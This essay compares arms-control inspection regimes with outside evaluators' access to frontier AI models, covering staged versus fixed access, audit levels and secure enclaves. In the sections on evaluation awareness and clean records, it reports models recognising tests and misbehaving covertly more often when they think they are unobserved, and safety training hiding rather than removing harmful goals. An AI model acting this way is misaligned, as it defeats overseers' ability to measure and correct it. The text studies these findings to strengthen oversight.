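After the baseline inspections, each government had a yearly quota of short-notice inspections. The treaty, published by the Reagan Library (1987), allowed 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. According to a Soviet account in the Federation of American Scientists' material, the inspectors flew in without saying where they wanted to go and had 24 hours to name a site; the hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and the inspection could last up to 24 hours.

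A limited number of visits was enough partly because the treaty also restricted where missiles could be. Until they were destroyed, intermediate-range missiles had to be at listed places or in transit between them, and no journey could last more than 25 days. Satellite photographs showing one missile parked anywhere else for a month would have revealed a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles the country had.

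Inspectors also kept a permanent watch on the gates of one factory in each country. In Utah, Soviet inspectors checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to contain a banned missile, according to *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012). American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, a Soviet town closed to foreigners until then. The Votkinsk factory assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one. The right to watch the gates would end early if, after the first two years, neither country assembled a missile with such a stage for 12 months in a row.

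Inspections were reduced over the years, but not because trust had grown. The treaty gave both countries three years to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles, and the inspection quota first fell when that period ended and there was much less to count. The remaining inspections ended in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Access was also never complete. Inspectors could not search places outside the agreed list, and at Votkinsk they could watch the factory gates but had no right to tour the factory. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviet Union surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. The United States then cut back its demands, partly for fear of espionage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*.

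The INF Treaty began with broad inspection rights that later narrowed, but it did not begin with full access. Its record is still good. Baker counts it among the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control and finds no known major failure in any of them, though this count cannot include undiscovered violations. The treaty gave broad rights over the missiles it covered, but it was also a first step towards inspecting long-range missiles.

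### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The IAEA's system comes closer to one in which access shrinks as the inspector's trust grows. Most countries have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires them to place all their nuclear material under inspection. Many have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more kinds of places, such as uranium mines and research centres.

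The extra access permits a stronger finding. With only the basic agreement, the IAEA normally concludes that a country's declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. With the protocol, it can also look for signs of undeclared material. If it completes its evaluation and finds no such signs, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use.

That finding allows inspectors to visit some facilities less often. To make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel, a country would first have to enrich fresh fuel further or extract plutonium from used fuel, and either process requires a specialised plant. If inspectors have good reason to think that no secret plant exists, they can safely check the fuel less often. In 2001 the IAEA expected to reduce its inspection effort on natural and low-enriched uranium and on used fuel for countries that qualified.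 It calls the resulting mix of measures integrated safeguards.

The IAEA can make fewer inspections while keeping its right to make more. According to its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), 53 countries were under integrated safeguards. The agency planned to tailor inspections to each country without changing either side's legal rights or duties. Inspectors would continue to concentrate on the most sensitive stages of nuclear work, and their experience in a country could affect how they exercised their rights there. If the IAEA came to doubt a country again, it could step up its inspections without negotiating a new agreement.

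Broad access does not guarantee that the IAEA will draw the broader conclusion. For 2024, it did so for 75 of the 137 countries that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material. A host that grants broad access may therefore wait years for lighter inspection, and the inspector decides when it qualifies.

The IAEA's rules widened over decades, even though inspection of an individual country can become lighter once it has accepted them. The agency had no additional protocol until 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret programme in Iraq before 1991. The slow growth of the rules may be the better guide for people founding the first inspection scheme for AI. Once a scheme exists, the IAEA's treatment of individual countries is a closer model for how to treat individual companies.

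### Openness and the decision to disarm

Wide access may have worked under the INF Treaty because both governments already wanted to give up the missiles. On 26 February 1987, the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate over the missiles separately from its other demands. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had recommended this the day before in a memorandum, now published by the National Security Archive. He argued mainly from American politics, saying that a scandal had weakened President Reagan and that only a major new initiative could produce an agreement before Reagan left office. No inspector had yet visited a missile base, so successful inspection cannot explain the decision.

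Still, the promise of inspection probably helped. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust and made the treaty possible. A government that planned to cheat would have had more to fear from such a promise, so the offer gave the Americans some evidence of Soviet intentions before the first visit.

South Africa raises the same doubt about cause and effect. It had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before IAEA inspectors began work there in late 1991, and it did not publicly admit to having built the weapons until 1993. Its openness helped other countries believe it had disarmed, but it had decided to disarm beforehand.

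Inspectors also have an easier job when the host has given something up entirely. American officials explained in August 1987 that they could manage with fewer inspections because the new plan would eliminate the missiles, while an earlier one would have let each side keep 100 warheads. Any missile found under a total ban is proof of cheating, so inspectors don't have to work out whether it is one of the legal ones.

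AI companies do not plan to give up their models. An evaluator has to recognise dangerous behaviour in a system that the company is still using and changing, which is more like policing the 100 warheads. The INF Treaty is therefore a weaker precedent than its record suggests. Broad access may be just as necessary for AI, but a company has less reason to offer it than a government that has decided to scrap its missiles.

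### Iraq's obstruction from 1991 to 1998

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in Iraq for banned weapons. Few countries have ever had a broader duty to give inspectors access, yet Iraq still controlled much of what they saw by delaying teams, withholding documents and closing sites to them. The inspectors left at the end of 1998 and did not return until 2002.

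The most serious objection to demanding full access at the outset is that a right of access does not guarantee the host's cooperation. A hostile host can withhold cooperation just as it could under a narrow agreement, and it may resist even more because it did not choose the terms.

Supporters of full access reply that a broad right is useful even when the host violates it. If inspectors have a clear right to enter a building, a locked door is evidence that the host has something to hide, whereas without that right they can infer very little from it.

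A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when innocent hosts rarely refuse. Suppose inspectors think there is a 50% chance that a host is cheating, and that a cheating host would refuse entry 90% of the time. If an innocent host would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of cheating to 90%. If an innocent host would refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises it only to 60%.

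Saddam Hussein limited inspectors' access partly to protect his own safety, which mattered more than American officials realised. A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of concealment when an agreement has removed the innocent reasons for refusing. An AI company could specify in advance that customer data and legal advice are off limits, and offer a secure room for viewing everything else. It would then have fewer legitimate reasons to withhold incident logs from an evaluator.

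Someone also has to act when a party refuses access. The Security Council could threaten Iraq with sanctions or force, and Iraq still did not cooperate steadily. An AI evaluator has no such powers, and its contract may not even let it publish that a company turned it away.

### What limited access misses in AI models

An evaluator whose access is too shallow can miss a danger in an AI model even when the company is honest, whereas the main worry in missile inspections is that the host will hide something. Casper and colleagues made the general case for deeper access in 2024. An evaluator who can only ask questions has to find a model's weaknesses largely by trial and error. With access to the model's internals, the evaluator can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the chance of a harmful answer, and use the result to build a much stronger attack.

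Charnock and colleagues apply this argument to tests for dangerous abilities. Safeguards on the public version of a model can hide its abilities, and limits on questions may leave an evaluator with too few answers for a reliable result. They add that better access can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test and see it in context. This gives a company with a safe model its own reason to grant that access.

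A more recent problem is *evaluation awareness*, in which a model recognises that it is probably being tested and behaves differently. It is the main subject of Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Some models write in their working notes, known as a chain of thought, that a situation looks like a test. An evaluator who can read the notes can see this happening, but needs more access to measure how much it affects the model's behaviour.

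In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the notes of the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary black-box test would have shown the misbehaviour but understated its rate by almost half. Outsiders could not have run this experiment through a normal connection to the model, because they cannot rewrite its notes midway.

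The notes can also leave out what matters. Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Reading activations is inexact, so the higher figure may include false signals. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns connected with evaluation awareness, in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This suggests that the patterns affect the models' behaviour.

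Apollo therefore asks for the raw chain of thought, the activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent of any technique a company uses to make a test seem real to its model. Apollo earns its income from evaluations of this kind, so it benefits if companies agree. But much of its evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

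These findings support deep access more clearly than early access. A company could let an evaluator ask questions for a week and open the model's internals the week after, and little would be lost if the model was not yet in use. The stronger reason to begin early is that evaluators need a baseline. According to Apollo, safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful goal without removing the goal. An evaluator who has examined the model before and after the training is better able to tell whether the goal is gone or only hidden. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model after the company has replaced it, so that others can repeat their tests.

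Deep access from the first day would also take preparation. Apollo suggests protected, isolated computing environments for the most sensitive work and says companies need to start building them now. The two superpowers had almost seven months between signing the INF Treaty and the first inspection, and they used the time to train escorts and prepare their bases. If an AI company starts building the secure environment only once a new model is ready, it will probably have to delay either the evaluation or the release.

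## The case for rules that do not depend on trust

Gradual widening and full access at the outset both require somebody to judge trust, which is difficult and open to dispute. Suppose an agreement gives an evaluator access to a company's incident logs once the evaluator has "proved reliable". After six months without a leak, the evaluator thinks it has met the condition and the company disagrees. They cannot settle the argument because they never agreed what would count as proof. A fixed date for opening the logs, such as 1 June, would have avoided this dispute.

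Some people would therefore tie access to things both sides can observe, such as a date, the size of a project or a formal complaint. But these rules would give a careless evaluator the same access as a careful one, so the host's secrets need protection that does not depend on the inspector's good character. These schemes usually provide it by limiting what inspectors can see or take away.

### Dates

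The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to fly observation aircraft over one another's territory with agreed cameras and other sensors. It took effect on 1 January 2002, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992). Each member must accept a yearly quota of flights, but in the first phase no member had to accept more than 75% of its quota, rounded down. The United States therefore had to accept at most 31 flights instead of 42, and Portugal one instead of two. Visiting aircraft also had to keep their infrared scanners switched off unless the host agreed to their use.

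In the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, these limits expire on 31 December of the third year after the year in which the treaty takes effect. They therefore ended in 2005 without any country having to decide whether the earlier flights had built up enough confidence.

The negotiators of Open Skies had a practical reason for its phases, although the treaty looks like a case of access widening with trust. Many countries did not yet own the aircraft and sensors that the treaty called for, according to an article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. The negotiators expected countries to use whatever they had at first and meet the full standard later.

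The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also delayed some inspections. Besides the chemicals on its control lists, it covers factories that make large amounts of ordinary organic chemicals, because some of them could be converted to make weapons. Governments had to declare these factories at once. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, inspections of them were to start at the beginning of the treaty's fourth year, unless a conference of the member states decided otherwise. Before that conference, the head of the inspectorate had to report on its experience with the more sensitive factories.

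So the members could learn from the early inspections, but the next stage would open by default. Under gradual widening, a reluctant host can prevent wider inspections simply by failing to decide. Here, a government that wanted more delay had to persuade the conference.

The convention also limits how much a host has to fear from these inspections. A computer can choose the sites at random, with some weight given to geography and to what is known about each site. An inspection lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it, and no site receives more than two a year. If a country has declared *n* sites in this category and a related one, the most inspections it must accept in a year is the smaller of

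3 + 0.05*n* and 20

A country with 100 sites would receive at most eight inspections, and one with 340 or more would receive at most 20. With these limits, a hostile inspector could not keep returning to a factory to learn its commercial secrets. An AI company could similarly agree to let an evaluator open a random sample of its incident logs each month from a fixed date.

### Suspicion

When access opens on a set date, no one has to suspect a violation first. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows any member with a concern about compliance to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The host cannot veto the request. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

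A host can still slow the inspectors down. Under the procedures on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it must be told at least 12 hours before the inspectors land which site they want to visit. If it disputes the site's boundary, it has 36 hours to bring them there and can then negotiate for up to 72 hours more. It may therefore have five days to remove evidence. Inspectors can check goods vehicles leaving the site during this time, but they may not search people or private cars.

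Managed access lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons once inspectors are inside. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove sensitive papers. It can also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. But if the host withholds full access to an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room is not being used for a banned purpose, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from a doorway.

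Access can also widen during an inspection. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as they find it necessary. They still have to negotiate how far they may go into a particular place, but they can decide from the evidence when to ask for more, without waiting for the host to trust them more.

The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), reported in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members had instead asked for less formal "contingency operations". Some governments did suspect violations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of violating the convention at its military base at Guantanamo Bay, but did not request a challenge inspection there.

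A government may have good reasons not to ask. Its request has to include the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival is hiding weapons, but only a 50% chance that inspectors would find them after five days of delay. It values a discovery at 10 and puts the cost of an unsuccessful inspection at 5. There is a 30% chance of a discovery, so the expected value is

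0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5

The government does not request an inspection, although it thinks the rival is probably cheating. If inspectors were certain to find any weapons, the expected value of a request would be 4, and the government would make one. Faster inspections would therefore be more effective, and governments would be more likely to request them.

The less formal alternatives depend more on the host. OPCW staff wanted to visit a Syrian military base that held undeclared items, some of which might have counted as chemical weapons. They and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit in 2025 because the area was not secure. Staff went in late January 2026, after Syria had supplied the information they needed to travel safely, according to the OPCW (2026). Syria was cooperating and the reason for the delay seems to have been genuine, but a host that wanted to keep inspectors out could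 give the same reason.

The right to a challenge inspection may still have deterred some violations, because a government cannot be sure that nobody will request one. After almost three decades without a request, though, the threat is presumably weaker.

### The size of the risk

Proposals for AI tend to tie access to danger. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Even Level 1 goes well beyond questioning the finished product. Evaluators would have at least 20 business days and would see the model's raw chain of thought. They would also test versions saved at different points in training and a version never trained to refuse harmful requests, and they could switch off the filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

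Level 2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each answer and a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests. At Level 3, evaluators could study and change the model's internal workings, read the company's full test reports, see a detailed breakdown of the training data and have more than 20 business days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues considered Level 2 clearly within reach for frontier companies, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried the white-box methods of Level 3 on a company's closed model.

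Such rules would raise the level of access with the size of the jump in capability in each release. This is attractive because an evaluator would not need a long record with the company to get deep access to a dangerous model. But someone has to measure the jump first, and may have only shallow access when doing so. In Apollo's experiment with o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour was about 13% in the ordinary test and 24% without the passages about being tested. A rule that granted Level 3 access only when the ordinary test showed a rate above 20% would have denied it.

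One way round this problem is to require a short period of deep access for every major model, then use the results to decide how long that access continues. Another is to base access on a quantity known before testing, such as the computing power used to train the model. Computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but good behaviour in tests cannot conceal it.

### What European law requires

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for companies that provide general-purpose models, requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues explain that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code does not specify what access each involves. They propose their three levels as an interpretation, in which Level 1 would be best practice, and so the minimum, and Level 3 would go beyond the state of the art. They warn that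 following best practice may not be enough to comply.

A standard defined this way can rise without a new negotiation. If several leading companies let evaluators fine-tune their models, fine-tuning may become best practice and other companies may have to offer it too. But the companies' own behaviour helps to set the standard. Charnock and colleagues place black-box access in Level 1 partly because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already gave evaluators that access before release. If no company offered more, the minimum would stay where it was.

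The EU's AI Act gives regulators firmer powers. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask a company for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.

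The first of these routes reverses a company's incentive to say little. Under gradual widening, a company can put off the next stage by withholding information, whereas under Article 92 an incomplete answer gives the Commission a reason to inspect the model. The Commission does not have to show that either side trusts the other. But it does have to recognise that an answer is incomplete, which may be difficult for an outsider who does not know what records the company keeps.

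### How much an audit takes on trust

A rule about access is easier to write if both sides know what a given amount of access can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in what auditors see and what they have to assume about the company.

| Level | What auditors can examine | What they still have to assume | Rough cost |
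|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of the model from outside, with limited company documents and some interviews | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents, staff in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
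| AAL-3 | All models, and any process or decision, over several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus computer hardware and unannounced visits, with several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The third column is the most useful part of the scheme. Conclusions still depend on trust, but the levels specify how much each one requires. An auditor at AAL-1 might truthfully report that three weeks of tests found no serious hacking ability, but a reader would know that this could not rule out a second, undisclosed model. At AAL-3, auditors could account for the company's computing power and confirm that it had carried out no large secret training run.

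Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 in the near term for the most advanced companies. They suggest, for example, that AAL-2 could apply to any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. Outsiders could apply this test without judging anyone's character, though they might disagree about how to measure three months. Brundage and colleagues do not specify which companies should face the two higher levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 was at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but they hoped both might be ready during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

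An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions no longer holds, and that auditors return after a major release or serious incident. A quiet year would then not exempt the company from the next review. At the lower levels, however, auditors may depend on the company to tell them about an incident.

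Several contributors to the paper work for METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain business if companies did what the paper proposes. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the paper presents them as such.

### Answering a question without revealing the secret

Coe and Vaynman showed that if inspection revealed only whether a host was complying, some deal would always be possible. Engineers have tried to build devices that reveal little more than that.

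Suppose inspectors want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. They could measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed measurement might reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* puts a computer between the detector and the inspectors. The computer checks the measurement against criteria both sides have agreed on, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, and shows the inspectors only a green or red light. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a simpler version of this, in which the host restricts the analysis of a sample to checking whether listed chemicals are present.

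Each side now has to trust the device. The host may fear that it secretly stores the measurement, while the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. If the host supplies two identical devices, the inspectors can choose one at random to take apart and use the other. If one of the two is rigged, they have a 50% chance of finding it, provided they would recognise the tampering. More devices would improve their chances.

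A green light also confirms only the properties that the two sides agreed to measure. A lump of plutonium might pass a test of mass without being a warhead. Inspectors could instead compare each object with a reference warhead, but they would first need to be sure that the reference warhead was real.

A *secure enclave* does a similar job for AI models. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The company loads its model and the evaluator loads its test questions. A program both have approved then runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as a score. The evaluator can therefore test the model without seeing its weights or showing the company the questions.

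OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials had so far involved only small systems not in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties still have to be online at the same time, and such tools need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

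Even with faster computers, an enclave would work best for tests that the evaluator can fully specify in advance. If the score is strange, the evaluator may want information that the approved program does not report, and would have to negotiate again to get it. Small disclosures can also add up. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities behind its answers, without seeing the model itself. So a company has to limit the number and precision of the answers as well as their subject.

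The evaluator also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the company uses. Both sides depend on the chip's maker. At AAL-4, auditors would destroy hardware samples to look for tampering, much as weapons inspectors might take apart one of two detectors.

### A staged agreement between the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that relies heavily on fixed rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone from building AI smarter than people at every mental task until this can be done safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement.

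The central rule depends on the total number of calculations used to train a model. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, banning training above 10²⁴ calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work. Below 10²², developers could proceed freely. A planned run of 5 × 10²³ would open the developer to monitoring before the model existed, however much the two governments trusted each other. Inspectors could check compliance because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

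This rule would become less reliable as researchers learned to train better models with fewer calculations. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Compliance with these restrictions is much harder to check than a chip count, and the proposed methods for checking it include interviews with researchers, embedded auditors and protection for whistleblowers.

The path to this agreement has six stages. In the first, the two countries issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin to track chips. In the second, they exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. The third stage brings negotiations and trials of methods for checking how chips are used, and in the fourth the full agreement takes effect. In the fifth, the world works on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth it puts the solutions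 into practice.

Scher and colleagues do not set an explicit condition for starting any of these stages. They give no date by which annual reports must lead to negotiations, and no test that the chip-monitoring trials must pass. The first three stages seem to depend on the two governments becoming confident enough to continue, as they would under gradual widening. The fourth requires the governments to accept a formal agreement. For the last, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as a research field with a record of solving safety problems over several years, but leave the details open to debate. They present the whole sequence as only one possible route.

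The strict rules begin at the fourth stage, and the two countries may have to rely on trust until then. A firmer version could make some of the earlier steps binding, for example by requiring negotiations to begin two years after the joint declaration unless both governments agreed to wait.

The draft's challenge inspections also depend more on consent than the Chemical Weapons Convention inspections on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. A host would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, which leaves much less time to hide evidence than the Convention does. But the agreement's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The two countries would still have their intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors at declared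 chip facilities, but a challenge inspection would be most useful at an undeclared facility.

### Negotiating the rules

A fixed rule saves the parties from arguing about trust at every stage, but parties that distrust each other must still agree on the rule. The Open Skies Treaty set a date for moving automatically to full quotas, but members negotiated the distribution of flights every year, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported, and a single objection was enough to prevent agreement.

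In 2018 Russia asked to fly over Georgia, and Georgia refused to support any distribution of flight quotas that included the request. The dispute between two of the treaty's 34 members stalled flights for all of them that year, according to BITS (2018), a security research centre in Berlin. The members did not agree on quotas until 22 October, when they approved a slightly different distribution so that flights could resume in 2019. The part of the scheme that members had settled in advance could not cause this kind of delay.

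Parties that distrust each other can also dispute a rule's definitions. A company that dislikes an evaluator can argue that its new model is not a "significant" jump in capability, and a government can deny that the evidence for a challenge inspection is "credible". Negotiators have to choose between terms like these, which can fit the danger closely, and a date or a number of calculations, which is harder to dispute but may open access at the wrong time or for the wrong model.

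One negotiation may achieve more than several. Suppose a company decides on four stages of access one at a time, with an independent 80% chance of agreeing to each. The chance that it agrees to all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A company with a 60% chance of accepting the whole schedule in advance would be more likely to reach the last stage, but its chance of giving the evaluator nothing would be 40% rather than 20%.

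The company might still abandon the schedule. Members of the Open Skies Treaty can leave with six months' notice, as the United States was doing in May 2020. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice, and a departing country would first have to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily may face no such penalty, so a date in its contract gives evaluators little assurance if the company can end the contract the day before.

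## What a clean record under limited access proves

Gradually widening inspection rights, unlike setting fixed rules, depends on what good conduct proves. When a host has passed its first inspections, or an inspector has kept the first secrets it learned, the other side expects the same conduct at the next stage. That expectation can be wrong because the early stage was too narrow to reveal bad conduct, or because bad conduct was not yet worthwhile.

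### How far clean inspections lower suspicion

Suppose inspectors think there is a 20% chance that a host is violating an agreement. Let *d* be the chance that a single inspection catches a violator, and assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent host. After *n* clean inspections, the chance that the host is violating the agreement is

0.2(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [0.2(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 0.8]

The numerator is the chance that the host is guilty and has escaped detection every time. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the host is innocent.

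Suppose the chance of a violation is 20% before any inspections. If each inspection would catch a violator 5% of the time, ten clean inspections lower that chance to about 13%. If each would catch a violator half the time, three clean inspections lower it to about 3%, which would take about 40 with the weaker method. If any violation would be outside the places inspectors may visit, no inspection can catch it, and the chance stays at 20% however often they return.

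The formula assumes that the inspections are independent, so that each is a fresh chance to catch a violator. In practice, repeated inspections tend to miss the same things. Suppose a violator is equally likely to hide its work inside the permitted area, where each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it, or outside, where these inspections cannot find it. The first inspection then has a 25% chance of catching a violator. Using 25% in the formula gives a 1.4% chance of a violation after ten clean inspections. The correct figure is 11%, and further inspections of the same area would hardly change it. A single clean inspection outside that area, if equally thorough, would lower it to about 6%.

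### When nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when none of the patients in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. They can use the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be without making a clean record very surprising. If the rate is π, the chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*:

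π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 trials the exact limit is 9.5%, close to the 10% that the rule gives. For 300 trials both are about 1%.

When a drug is reported to have caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If researchers notice only a fraction *d* of the events, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). If an evaluator runs 300 tests on an AI model with a method that notices one act of sabotage in ten, and sees none, the limit on the model's true rate of sabotage is 10% rather than 1%.

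The trials must also be independent and resemble the situation they are meant to predict. An evaluator that asks 300 versions of one question may learn little more than it would from asking once. A model that recognises tests, as o3 sometimes did in Apollo's experiment, could behave well in all 300 trials and differently once deployed.

### What an inspector's good conduct predicts

A host can apply the same reasoning to an inspector, but it is usually less likely to notice a violation, because leaks are hard to trace. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its evaluator is dishonest. Suppose also that a dishonest evaluator would leak once a year and that the company would trace one leak in 20. Ten years without a known leak would then lower the chance that the evaluator is dishonest only to 13%, as in the first example.

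A spy who is waiting for better secrets does nothing wrong in the early stages, so the host has nothing to detect. A spotless record can even count slightly against an inspector. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an inspector is honest and a 10% chance that the inspector is a trained spy. An honest inspector has a 5% chance each year of making a small mistake that the host notices, while a spy never makes one. After ten spotless years, the chance that the inspector is a spy has risen from 10% to about 16%.

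Small early stakes can still expose a dishonest inspector if it loses enough by waiting, as in Watson's models. If the value of the secrets grows by a factor *g* from one stage to the next, and the inspector weights the next stage by δ relative to this one, the host has to keep *g* below 1/δ.

Suppose the secrets in the last stage are worth 100 times as much as those in the first. Against an opportunist with a δ of 0.5, the host can almost double the value at each step and reach the last stage in seven steps. Against an intelligence service, which might have a δ of 0.9, the host could raise the value by only about 11% at each step and would need 44 steps. At three months a step, that would take 11 years instead of less than two. Even at this slow pace, the host would not expose an inspector who can steal unnoticed at every stage.

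Early stages are a better test of carelessness, because a careless inspector does not choose when to make mistakes. The theft of METR's key in March 2026 revealed a weakness in its security when no sensitive material was at risk. Such an incident, or the lack of one, gives a company some evidence of how the evaluator would handle more valuable information.

But a clean record under limited access cannot show how an inspector would use freedoms it does not yet have. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reported that SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and that Anthropic will consider expanding its access and publication rights after the review. Anthropic can learn from the review whether SecureBio is competent and discreet, but not what SecureBio would publish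 if it didn't need approval. An evaluator hoping for wider rights also has a reason to soften its criticism until it gets them. There is no sign that SecureBio has done this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections of the nuclear material and installations it declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) recounts that it nevertheless ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for a decade without detection. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames a general assumption that countries would keep their treaty promises. Most of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre. For those buildings *d* was close to zero, so the years of clean inspections were almost no evidence about them.

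The inspectors were apparently right about the material they did check. After the Gulf War, the IAEA accounted for all the declared reactor fuel. But Iraq had planned to misuse that fuel too. In 1995 Iraqi officials described a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, from the fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. The work was already behind schedule when air raids stopped it in January. According to the IAEA, the plan would have involved a "blatant and readily detectable violation" of Iraq's agreement. Inspectors might still have detected it too late if Iraq had extracted the uranium between inspections. Iraq had kept a good record with the fuel only until it saw more to gain by breaking the agreement.

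The IAEA (2003) found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in producing a nuclear weapon, though it had made significant progress before April 1991. The Security Council gave inspectors much broader rights that month, but Iraq still denied having worked on weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq first admitted to such research in October, during the seventh inspection under the broader rights. A decade of narrower inspections had not produced this admission, though Iraq's recent defeat in war may also have contributed to it.

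This failure led to the Additional Protocol, adopted on 15 May 1997 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Additional Protocol Adopted*). Baute believes that inspectors with the protocol's wider rights could have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. They could also have checked a fuller Iraqi declaration against published sources and information from other governments, and learned of Iraq's intentions before it invaded Kuwait. Baker notes that the political obstacles to inspecting suspect sites are much greater under the basic agreement than under the protocol.

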